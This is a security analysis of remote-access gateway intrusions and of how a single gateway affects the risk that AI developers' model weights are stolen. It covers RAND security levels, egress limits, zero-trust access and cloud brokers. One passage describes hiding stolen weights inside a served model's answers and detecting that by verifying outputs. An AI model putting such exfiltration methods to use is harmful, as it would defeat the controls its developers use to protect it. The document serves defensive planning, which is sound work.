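An intruder may no longer need a flaw by the time it is patched. Mandiant reports that in 2025 UNC5221 took valid credentials from gateways' configuration files and used them to log in to the VPN. At one victim, it exported a backup of the system that managed privileged passwords and uploaded it to a cloud storage service. The group could then extract the passwords where the victim had no monitoring.

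Espionage intrusions also go undetected for longer than most. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its findings, gives a median of 122 days before detection, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds (Kutscher, 2026). An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days will often have lost the record of how the attacker got in by the time it detects the intrusion. Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrative activity for at least a year. A year is still four weeks less than the 393 days that the BRICKSTORM attackers stayed hidden on average.

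### Flaws that looked minor

Attackers took over gateways using CVE-2026-8452, which Citrix described as a way to crash a NetScaler device, and CVE-2025-22457, which Ivanti classed as an ordinary bug.

Mistakes like these matter because few organisations can install every fix promptly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, using scan data from more than 13,000 organisations, found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Even at their best, organisations fixed only 30 to 40% of cases in the first week.

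Those figures cover all kinds of software, and owners of edge devices may do somewhat better. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reported, from the previous edition, that these owners had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in their devices, in a median of 32 days. Even 32 days is far too slow for a flaw like Citrix Bleed, which intruders used against Xfinity six days after the fix. *Citrix Vulnerabilities Rising* (Bogati, 2025) found more than 28,000 NetScaler devices still exposed to CVE-2025-7775 two days after Citrix had fixed it.

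Most organisations have only a few gateways among thousands of other machines, so they can treat every gateway update as urgent, whatever severity the vendor gives it, even if they have to rank updates for the other machines.

### Tokens or the whole device

Ending all sessions shuts out an attacker who has only a stolen token, as in Citrix Bleed. In most of the other campaigns, attackers ran commands on the gateway itself, so victims had to consider rebuilding or replacing the device. Token theft is easier to stop but can be harder to notice, because it may leave no trace on the gateway.

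The attackers also differed in how they chose victims. UNC2630 targeted American defence contractors, whereas many criminals choose a device first and then attack whichever companies run it. At-Bay (2026), a cyber insurer, found appliances made by SonicWall, another gateway vendor, in 86% of attacks by the ransomware group Akira. Adam Tyra, an At-Bay security chief, said that running a specific type of appliance had affected a company's ransomware risk more than its industry, size or security budget.

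How far the damage spread depended largely on the network behind the gateway, as at MITRE and the infrastructure operator. But segmenting that network does little to protect data that passes through the compromised gateway itself. Mandiant describes UNC5807, a Chinese-linked espionage group that copied live traffic on network devices in the telecommunications sector, including readable passwords and some of the intelligence it wanted. An intruder on a remote-access gateway could collect data in a similar way, because the gateway decrypts staff sessions.

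Damage can also spread to other organisations. Mandiant found that several espionage groups, including a suspected UNC5221 cluster, had broken into service providers to steal data from the providers' customers.

### How large a share of attacks involves edge devices

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, of which 14 (16%) were in edge devices. They think 14 is probably too low, because most edge devices cannot run endpoint-monitoring software. State-sponsored espionage groups favoured edge devices much more than other attackers did. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to these groups involved edge devices and security appliances.

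In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in through exploits of all kinds in 32% of the intrusions whose starting point the firm could identify. The three flaws its investigators saw most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, not in gateways. Attackers used "external remote services", a category that includes VPNs, in 23.8% of cases. That figure includes logins with stolen passwords, so it does not show how often attackers exploited the gateway itself.

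Verizon found that exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches. Network devices were involved in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Part of the long-term rise comes from Verizon moving remote-access cases from its server category to its network category. But its previous report put the earlier figure at 0.3%, so the 1.5% appears to be corrected for this change and the rise to 5% largely real. The dataset is weighted towards crime, with ransomware in 48% of breaches.

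Insurers' figures for VPNs are much higher, but they concern ransomware. At-Bay says 73% of ransomware attacks on its customers in 2025 began with a VPN. Coalition found that VPNs played a part in 59% of ransomware cases where it could confirm the technology involved, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Coalition's customers with a VPN login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to suffer an incident as those without one.

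Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. At-Bay sells a monitoring service and reports that only businesses with that kind of service avoided full encryption by ransomware. Coalition has its own incident-response team. But an insurer loses money if it misjudges which customers are risky, so it has good reason to measure carefully. A more serious problem is that companies with VPNs probably tend to be larger and have more to steal, so the comparison probably overstates the risk that the VPN itself adds.

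For NetScaler alone, most threat activity seems to come from spies. Zorz quotes an estimate by Satnam Narang of Tenable that roughly two-thirds of threat activity against the product over seven years involved APT groups, the category that covers most state-backed attackers. Ransomware groups and their affiliates made up the other third. Narang does not explain in the statement how Tenable counted "activity", so the proportion is only a rough guide. The estimate is compatible with the insurers' data, because companies rarely file claims for espionage they have not detected.

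### Are these products unusually weak?

The main argument against Citrix and Ivanti is that their security problems keep recurring. Coalition's *Data & Insights* noted in March 2026 that businesses had to patch a "bleed"-style NetScaler leak for the third time in three years. Ivanti's customers faced two serious campaigns by the same group within about three months in 2024 and 2025. A vendor that keeps fixing the same kind of mistake has probably not dealt with its cause.

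The insurer At-Bay found that users of Cisco and Citrix SSL VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer ransomware in 2024 as businesses with no detectable VPN. Popularity alone doesn't account for this result. An exploit for a common product reaches more victims, but At-Bay said it had adjusted for how common each product was, according to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools*. The multiple was 5.8 for SonicWall and 5.5 for Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, so the differences between brands were small compared with the difference between having one of these VPNs and having none.

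A year later, SonicWall was the most targeted VPN in At-Bay's claims, mainly because of the Akira gang. If one gang can change the ranking that quickly, the ranking reflects attackers' choices at least as much as software quality.

State-backed attackers have also targeted vendors other than Citrix and Ivanti. TrendAI, a security company's research team, found that they exploited critical flaws in products from most major edge-device vendors between 2024 and 2026. Charrier and colleagues name Cisco and Fortinet, which make networking and security equipment, as common targets.

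Attackers and researchers who have studied a product tend to return to it, because what they learned helps them with later flaws. UNC5221 learned how Ivanti's upgrade system worked and could use that knowledge again with the next flaw. Researchers who have analyzed one NetScaler fix are well placed to find what it missed. A rival product with just as many flaws, but fewer people looking for them, would have a shorter public record.

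Differences in detection also distort the comparison. Ivanti's integrity checker helped reveal the attacks disclosed in January 2025, so better detection added a campaign to the product's record. A gateway whose owner had no way to detect intruders might look safer.

Old code may also contribute. NetScaler dates from 1997 and kept its original components when Citrix added remote access to it. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for network devices, quotes JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, blaming "the legacy architecture that exists in these opaque devices". Opet was criticising devices at the network edge in general, which accounted for half of the critical vulnerabilities his bank dealt with in the past year.

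The errors are ordinary. Charrier and colleagues found that security and networking products often failed to check input or permissions properly, mistakes that vendors know how to prevent. Verizon found that 89% of organisations had to patch memory-safety flaws, a class that includes buffer overflows, about 30 years after a well-known paper explained how to exploit them.

The evidence is therefore stronger against edge devices as a class than against Citrix and Ivanti in particular. Their repeated failures give a buyer good reason to distrust both vendors, but do not show that another brand of gateway would be safer.

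### AI and the disclosures of 2026

Citrix fixed six NetScaler flaws on 30 June 2026, eight on 27 September and, counting related software, twelve in November. Citrix said the November fixes followed an AI-assisted review of its code, so AI helps to explain that batch. The statement does not cover the September batch, which included two flaws that attackers found first.

AI-assisted searches have increased the number of known flaws in other products. Eclypsium reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox during testing with Mozilla. Microsoft fixed more than 500 flaws in the first five months of 2026 and credited AI-assisted analysis for part of the increase. AI may also have contributed to NetScaler disclosures before November, but these examples do not establish that.

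It is harder to tell how much AI has helped attackers find gateway flaws. Charrier and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that attackers would use it to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits faster. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* found that exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken social engineering as a way in, at 38% of cases, and took this as a sign that attackers find AI-enabled exploitation easier than deceiving people. However, the percentage alone does not show which tools the attackers used.

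Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, but its data end before the more capable models of 2026. Verizon drafted its discussion of AI bug-finding in February 2026 and had to update it within months because the models had improved so much. It advised organisations to prepare for many patches.

If vendors use AI to find many more of their own mistakes, the number of flaws they disclose will become a poorer measure of how safe a product is. The number of those flaws that attackers were already using will matter more. By that measure, Citrix's customers were worse off in September, when attackers were already using two of the eight flaws, than in November, when Citrix disclosed more flaws but had found them in its own review.

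## Whether one gateway concentrates risk for an organisation holding model weights

Model weights are harder to steal if an organisation keeps them in a few closely monitored places. Sending all staff through one gateway to reach them is a separate decision, and it can make theft easier or harder. That depends mainly on whether an intruder who controls the gateway must still get past other barriers to reach the weights.

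### Where the advice comes from

Researchers and AI developers commonly use the five security levels described in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time), and listed 38 ways to steal weights.

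| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant staff, with logs and MFA |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; remote work only through a VPN; hardware keys |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A few central stores; restricted interfaces; several people's approval for any copy; two independent layers of defence |
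| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND includes a VPN in security level 2 (SL2), which is meant to stop opportunistic professionals but not states. Each higher level keeps the measures of the lower ones, so an organisation at SL3 may still run a VPN gateway. But at SL3 RAND tells organisations to assume that attackers have zero-days or inside access, and it adds barriers that should hold if the gateway fails. In 2024 RAND considered SL5, its highest level, out of reach.

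RAND also cites SSL VPN flaws as an example of weaknesses that attackers exploit within days of a patch. Yet it gives organisations 21 days to install security updates on production systems at SL2, and seven days to install critical ones at SL3. Xfinity's intruders got in six days after the patch, so an organisation could have met the SL3 deadline and still patched too late.

Later work is stricter about remote access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a cross-industry task force, prohibits all external connections to the network on which a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models. Staff can work from another city, but only in an office that meets the same physical standard, and they cannot log in from home. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device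 does not expose it. The draft lists as an open question whether such links can withstand an attack by a state.

This standard assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer of frontier models might need to plan for such an attack, though few other organisations do.

### The case for central access

An attacker can take a copy of the weights that a researcher left on another server, however well the company guards its main store. If the company keeps the weights in a few central stores, the security team knows which machines to update and watch, and nobody can make another copy without permission.

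Laptops are a particular problem because they leave the building. RAND describes states searching devices at airports and intruders reaching them in hotel rooms. It also recounts a breach at LastPass, a password-management company. Attackers got into an employee's home computer through a flaw in media software, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. They recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

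Thin clients limit the damage from a stolen laptop, but they help less against malware that needs only the password, as in the LastPass case. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, so few people would carry a whole model on a laptop anyway. Thin clients may help more by keeping smaller things off laptops, such as source code, access keys and details of a model's design.

A gateway also gives the organisation one place to enforce its access rules. The gateway can block out-of-date laptops, require a hardware key, record every connection and cut off employees who leave. Without it, every system that staff reach from outside would be directly exposed to the internet, and the organisation would have to apply those rules correctly on each one.

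For the weights, however, most of the benefit comes from central storage. A developer could get that benefit without relying on one gateway by keeping its weights in two data centres and checking every request there, whatever route staff use to connect.

### The case against

An attacker who compromises a laptop usually gets one person's access, but a gateway flaw can expose everyone's tokens or passwords at once, including those of administrators and the security staff who would investigate the break-in.

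An attacker with an unused exploit can also choose when to use it, such as when a developer finishes training a new model or during a holiday. A 2017 RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider discovering it. That interval may be shorter now that vendors such as Citrix use AI to review their code, but an organisation still cannot tell whether someone already holds an exploit for its gateway.

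Exploits are cheap compared with the model weights they might help to steal. RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. An exploit only gets an attacker past the gateway, so the full theft would cost more. But a state may not have to buy the exploit. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the vendor.

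AI may make exploits easier to find. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which raised concerns about models that can find and exploit unknown flaws. A thief who stole such a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it to search for flaws in other gateways.

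Relying on one gateway also makes it harder to respond to an attack. In September 2026, a NetScaler customer with no other route for remote access had to choose between leaving a vulnerable device online and stopping remote work, which could have cut off the engineers it needed for the response if they were working from home.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 500 laptops. This example uses only invented numbers to show how the risks combine, not to estimate them for a real company.

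Without a gateway, each laptop has a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise, and 2% of compromises lead to the weights, so the yearly risk from each laptop is 0.5% × 2% = 0.01%. The chance that at least one of the 500 laptops leads to the weights is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500, or about 4.9% a year.

With a gateway, staff keep no data on their laptops and the gateway enforces the company's rules, so only 0.5% of laptop compromises lead to the weights. The risk from laptops falls to about 1.2% a year. But the gateway itself has a 10% yearly chance of compromise. If *s* is the share of gateway compromises that reach the weights, the total yearly risk is:

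1 − (1 − 0.012) × (1 − 0.10 × *s*)

The total risk with a gateway exceeds the 4.9% risk without one only if *s*, the share of gateway compromises that reach the weights, is more than about 37%. If *s* is 5%, the total is about 1.7%, roughly a third of the risk without a gateway. If *s* is 50%, the total is about 6.2%, and the company would have been safer without the gateway.

The threshold changes a great deal with the inputs:

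| Change to the example | Risk without a gateway | Laptop risk with a gateway | Gateway design is worse if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1.2% | 37% |
| Gateway has a 30% yearly chance of compromise | 4.9% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Gateway has a 3% yearly chance of compromise | 4.9% | 1.2% | Never worse |
| Gateway lowers the 2% only to 1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Each laptop has a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise | 1.0% | 0.25% | 7.5% |
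| Only 50 laptops can reach the weights | 0.5% | 0.12% | 3.7% |

A company with well-protected laptops, or where few people can reach the weights, has less to gain from a gateway, so it needs stronger barriers behind the gateway to justify having one. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people at most, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

#### What the independence assumption hides

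The calculation assumes that laptops are compromised independently of one another. But they probably run the same operating system and much of the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case, all 500 laptops are always compromised together, in 0.5% of years, so the yearly risk without a gateway is only about 0.5%. The gateway barely lowers that risk, and raises it if more than about 0.4% of its own compromises reach the weights. Real laptops fall somewhere between these extremes, so the 37% threshold is probably too high.

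The example also treats *s* as the same for every attacker. A group that can find a gateway zero-day is more likely than a ransomware gang to get past the barriers behind it. An average across all gateway break-ins would therefore understate the danger to a developer that states target.

The two routes are linked. An attacker can use a password stolen from a laptop to exploit a gateway flaw that works only after login, and can use a gateway to steal laptop users' passwords. A fixed yearly chance of a breach also fits random attacks better than attacks by a determined opponent who keeps trying until something works.

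Public evidence is not enough to estimate the missing numbers. Insurers' data mostly cover ransomware, and well-documented intrusions, such as those at MITRE and the BRICKSTORM victims, are too few to give a percentage for *s*.

### What stands between a gateway and the weights

A developer has more control over *s* than over the gateway's flaws. An intruder on the gateway may already have an administrator's password and an open session, so the system that stores the weights should not accept either as proof of identity. It can instead require a separate account and a hardware key. At SL2, RAND recommends requiring the key for every sensitive action, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. An intruder who controls an engineer's session could still wait for her to use the key, but would then have little time to act.

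The machines that hold the weights also need to be separate, and at SL3 they do not share hardware with less secure uses. If the administrators' console is separate too, this makes it harder to copy the weights through a virtualisation server, as the BRICKSTORM attackers did with domain controllers.

#### Approval by two people

RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Copying the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. But if the approvers all work through the same gateway, one intruder might take over all their sessions. Each approver should therefore confirm the request with a hardware key, on a system that the gateway cannot control.

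At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code controlling access to the weights take effect. The delay should stop an attacker with access to several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. It would be just as useful against an attacker who had taken over those employees' sessions through a gateway.

#### Encryption

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key, so the key must be stored where the thief cannot reach it. RAND recommends keeping every key in a key-management system from SL2 upwards, rather than in plain text where an intruder could copy it.

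A model's weights must be decrypted for it to run. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the method in 2024, though it was not yet ready for production use. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, because some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips depended on the security of the host computer's main processor, and an attacker might get data out by combining operations that were each permitted.

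#### Counting the layers

RAND counts two defences as independent only if each should hold after the other has failed completely. By this test, a gateway's login page, MFA check and session control count as one defence, because an attacker who takes over the device defeats all three. An organisation that counts them as three would overestimate its protection.

### How much time an egress limit buys

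An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. Because weights are so large, the limit slows their theft even if nobody has recognised the intruder. One terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Limit | Time to remove 1 terabyte | Time to remove 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
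| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. A model often still works well when each weight is stored in 4 bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory. It gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example limit for a single interface at SL3.

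The limit must also account for how long an intruder might go unnoticed. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker who stayed hidden for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM intrusions, could remove about 42 terabytes. If the limit were the only protection, it would have to be about 0.24 megabits per second to keep an attacker from removing 1 terabyte in that time, and about 0.024 to protect 100 gigabytes. A 10-megabit limit is useful only if someone is likely to notice the transfer within hours or days.

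A limit on outgoing data would not work well at the gateway, because hundreds of remote desktops send a constant stream of screen images through it, and that takes far more capacity than is safe for the weights. The limit should instead apply to the machines that hold the weights. At SL4, RAND wants it built into the hardware, for instance with limited-capacity cables, because an intruder could change a limit set in software. It suggests allowing out at most 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying out the full weights would take 20 years, and a copy a tenth of the size would take two.

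Limits on individual users give weaker protection when one gateway flaw can expose every user's account. RAND suggests that up to 50 researchers might each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker using all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months and could remove 100 gigabytes in two. The organisation therefore also needs a cap on the total data that all users can remove.

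Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Developers have to move large files, especially between data centres. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit, but acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

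Serving customers is another difficulty because a popular model's answers add up to a large amount of data, in which an attacker could try to hide weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that each answer is one the model could plausibly have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data. The aim is to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. All these methods rely on weights being much larger than the data that must leave, so they would protect a small but dangerous model less well.

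### What AI developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described some of their controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced more than 100 security measures alongside the Claude Opus 4 model. They include requiring two people to approve access to weights, restricting which programs can run on company computers, and setting preliminary limits on outbound data. The company expects to lower those limits until it is very difficult to remove the weights before someone notices, even for an attacker who has "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems. A gateway break-in could give an attacker that level of access. The announcement does not give the limits' current values.

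Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures as protection against non-state attackers. However, the post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a passage from the company's policy that also covers state-sponsored programmes using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" but not new attack chains. By that wording, the policy would cover a state that joined the mass attacks on NetScaler devices after 27 September 2026, but probably not the targeted zero-day intrusions earlier that month.

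OpenAI's controls are broadly similar. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect". Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists approval by several people for access, private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic and undisclosed detection measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relays a Financial Times report that the company keeps internal systems offline unless internet access is explicitly approved. OpenAI also says in a document on its work with governments that it uses zero-trust architecture and hardware-backed security.

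In August 2026 SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI was further isolating the research systems that run untrusted code or code written by its models. The company was responding to its models' growing hacking abilities and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stronger isolation should also hinder a human intruder who entered through a gateway.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can do little to check them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that estimate is right, most had reached the level at which RAND recommends a VPN, but not the level meant for state attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies differed widely. Some had committed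 to protecting weights from criminals and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

The public record of the Citrix, Pulse Secure and Ivanti campaigns does not show that any frontier AI developer uses these gateways or has lost weights through one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by any route as of December 2025, before the 2026 attacks. RAND had counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, developed by Meta and Mistral, but did not link either to a gateway.

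This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Developers have good reason not to reveal which remote-access products they use. Most of the victims in these campaigns remain unnamed, and some intruders stayed hidden for longer than their victims kept logs.

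## Ways to give remote access without relying on one gateway

All remote access needs some system that decides who gets in. The alternatives to a single gateway hide that system from strangers, limit what it can reach or add a second barrier behind it. Some also have an outside company run that system, and the company's security then matters as much as the gateway's did.

### Zero-trust access and Google's BeyondCorp

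A conventional gateway admits a user to a network, whereas zero-trust access checks the user and the device for each application. Google started work on the best-known version, BeyondCorp, after the 2009 Operation Aurora attack, according to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website promoting the design. Google's first paper, *BeyondCorp* (2014), argued that an attacker who gets through a company's firewall can reach its internal network fairly easily. Google therefore decided to do without a privileged internal network and move its internal applications onto the internet.

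An engineer who opens one of these applications first reaches a proxy, a server that relays traffic to the application. The proxy requires her to log in and checks her laptop against an inventory of known devices. *BeyondCorp* (2016) describes a service that continuously updates this inventory, and trust tiers that determine what each device may access. A laptop that has missed its updates might still have access to the staff calendar but not the source code. If the request passes, the proxy forwards it to that one application.

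This would have limited several of the recorded attacks. An intruder with a password stolen from a Pulse Secure gateway in 2019 could not have used it from his own computer, because that computer would not be in the inventory. The intruders who broke into Pulse Secure gateways in 2021 would not have received an internal network address from which to try to access other machines.

But the proxy is still exposed to the internet, and an attacker who could run code on it might take over any session passing through it. Google chose a central proxy because building the checks into every application would have slowed its developers down. Customers who buy a zero-trust product from a gateway vendor may also get the gateway's flaws, as Ivanti's customers did.

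The design also depends on an accurate inventory, which takes years to build in a large company. Twingate's *Google BeyondCorp* says Google's project began in 2011 and took most of the decade. Twingate sells a VPN replacement, so it benefits if building one in-house looks difficult. A small developer with a few hundred identical laptops would have a much easier job than Google did.

### Access through a cloud broker

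A cloud broker is a remote-access service run by an outside company. A small program inside the customer's network, often called a connector, opens an outgoing connection to the broker, so the customer has no device waiting for connections from the internet. Staff also connect to the broker, which checks the user and the device, then joins the two connections to give access to one application.

If a customer worked this way and had switched off its old gateway, attackers could not have reached any of the gateway flaws used in these campaigns. Their internet scans would have found the broker instead. A provider can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once, without waiting for thousands of IT departments to patch. According to Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC Gateway CVE-2023-4966 Remediation*, Citrix Bleed did not affect customers of Citrix's managed cloud services.

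In CISA's *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security* (2024), five agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand urged organisations to review the risks of their VPNs and consider granting access to individual applications instead. CISA had by then counted more than 22 exploited flaws related to VPN compromise. The agencies described brokers that require users to log in again periodically and recheck them fully when they open another application, as well as cloud packages known as SSE and SASE, which combine a broker with web filtering and firewalls.

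They acknowledged that some VPNs are more secure than others, and advised each organisation to analyse its own risks before deciding whether to switch.

Some of the material behind this advice comes from companies that sell related products. The agencies cite Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, to explain SASE, and Imprivata, which sells access-control products, on the problems of VPNs. Waterfall Security, which makes one-way network hardware, contributed to the guide, which recommends such hardware. The agencies say SASE makes security easier and lowers costs but give no figures, and they say little about what happens if attackers break into the broker.

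CISA has also published guidance on replacing federal agencies' older internet gateways with SASE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust*. Previously, agencies sent all their internet traffic through a few central access points.

### When the provider loses the key: Storm-0558

A broker serves many customers, so one break-in could expose all of them. An identity provider, which other systems rely on to confirm who has logged in, carries the same risk. In 2023, attackers known as Storm-0558 stole email from Microsoft's cloud customers, and no customer could have prevented it.

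Microsoft's services recognise a logged-in user by a digitally signed token. Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked signatures, the key also worked for business and government mailboxes. The attackers could therefore forge valid tokens for those mailboxes and get in without a password or an MFA code.

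The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, concluded in 2024 that the Storm-0558 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The attackers had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys in 2021, after the manual procedure caused an outage, so the 2016 key the attackers used still worked. The Board found that other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had got the key.

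Microsoft also failed to notice the theft. The State Department discovered it in June 2023, because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers did and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access.

The Board described Storm-0558 as a group assessed to be affiliated with China. This attribution is firmer than the suspicions about UNC5221 because it comes from an official body, but it is less specific than the governments' finding on APT29.

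A popular gateway is a shared risk too. Attackers infected thousands of Ivanti gateways in January 2024, whereas Storm-0558 entered 22 organisations. But Storm-0558 probably chose to stop at 22, since nothing suggests that the key worked only for those victims. An Ivanti customer could at least disconnect its gateway and have someone examine it, while a Microsoft customer could do little except read whatever logs it had bought.

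A broker is probably still an improvement for a company that takes weeks to update its gateway. The choice is harder for a developer of frontier models, because a state that wants the weights may have a further reason to attack the broker, which is to reach its other customers. The developer can use a broker or an outside identity provider for ordinary work, but the weight store should check a hardware key itself, so that a forged token alone does not give access to the weights.

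### VPN protocols with less exposed code

An SSL VPN gateway usually runs a web server with login pages and scripts, and anyone on the internet can send requests to much of it. SSL VPNs have no common standard, so each maker writes its own version. In May 2024, Norway's National Cyber Security Centre recommended replacing SSL VPNs because attackers kept exploiting serious flaws in them, according to Vumetric's *Norway recommends replacing SSL VPN to prevent breaches* (2024).

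The Norwegian agency recommended IPsec with IKEv2. IPsec encrypts network traffic, and IKEv2 is how the two ends identify each other and agree on keys. Both follow published standards, and neither needs a public web page. TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* reports that the agency suggested completing the change by the end of 2025, with 5G mobile broadband as the fallback where IPsec is impossible. Critical infrastructure had until the end of 2024, according to SoS-VO's *Norway Recommends Replacing SSL VPN to Prevent Breaches*, a digest from a security research network.

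WireGuard is a newer protocol whose original Linux version has only about 4,000 lines of code. It does not respond to a computer whose key it does not already have, so a scanner cannot detect it.

A device without the web portal would have avoided the 2019 flaws in Citrix and Pulse Secure, the Ivanti chain of January 2024 and the NetScaler flaws in federated login, because they were all in web-facing code. Changing the protocol on the same appliance may help much less, because some flaws, such as CVE-2026-88771, do not depend on how the customer uses the device.

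Simpler code can still contain serious mistakes. In December 2025 the firewall maker WatchGuard fixed a flaw in its IKEv2 software that let outsiders run code, and said attackers were already trying to exploit it. An IPsec gateway is also still a single device that every remote user passes through. With WireGuard, the organisation has to distribute and revoke keys itself, and add MFA separately because the protocol has no user login. I expect many organisations would buy a commercial product to handle this, which would bring back some of the code they wanted to avoid.

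### Two gateways from different makers

An organisation can also put two gateways in series. The first admits staff to a small network that contains only the second, which comes from another maker and requires its own login. If the laptop itself opens the second connection inside the first, an intruder on the first gateway sees only encrypted traffic bound for the second. The US National Security Agency requires a similar double layer when agencies use commercial products to carry classified data over public networks.

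This would have stopped or delayed any attacker with an exploit for only one product, including most of those who joined in after a vulnerability was disclosed. It would be a weaker defence against the best-equipped groups, such as UNC5221, which have had zero-days in more than one maker's products. Still, such a group would have to use two valuable exploits on one victim, and the second attack would come from a place where any unusual traffic should raise an alarm.

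The two gateways must not share passwords or an identity provider, because an attacker who captures a working login at the first may be able to use it at the second. The organisation also has twice as many emergency updates to install, and remote work stops if either device fails.

### Session tokens tied to a device

An ordinary session token works on any computer, which is why Citrix Bleed was so useful to attackers. A device-bound token works only with a private key held in a security chip on the user's laptop. The laptop creates the key at login and gives the gateway the matching public key. The gateway regularly sends the laptop a new challenge to sign, and ends the session if the signature is missing or wrong.

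Google's version for Chrome, Device Bound Session Credentials, uses short-lived tokens. The browser must sign a challenge to get each new one, so a thief can use a copied token only until it expires.

Device binding would have defeated most of the session theft in Citrix Bleed and CitrixBleed 2, because the private key is never in the gateway's memory. It would not have reliably protected MITRE, because the intruders there exploited flaws that let them run commands on the gateway, so they could have interfered with the check. It also doesn't help against a stolen signing key like the one Storm-0558 used, since an attacker who can write tokens can name their own device in them.

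Customers cannot add this protection on their own, because the gateway and the program on the laptop must both support it. Customers also need a rule for devices without a suitable chip, because attackers will look for those devices if they still receive ordinary tokens.

### A separate path to the most sensitive systems

The strictest option keeps the main gateway for email and ordinary work but gives it no route to the most valuable systems. The few people who need those systems use a different entry point, with separate laptops and with accounts that don't exist on any other system. For model weights, this entry point might accept connections only from a company office.

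The Australian Signals Directorate's *Mitigation strategies for edge devices* supports separating accounts. It warns against linking edge devices to the main corporate directory or using one identity provider across several security zones. The intelligence agency has seen the state-backed groups APT40 and Volt Typhoon exploit such links, and mentions a gateway service account that could search the corporate directory.

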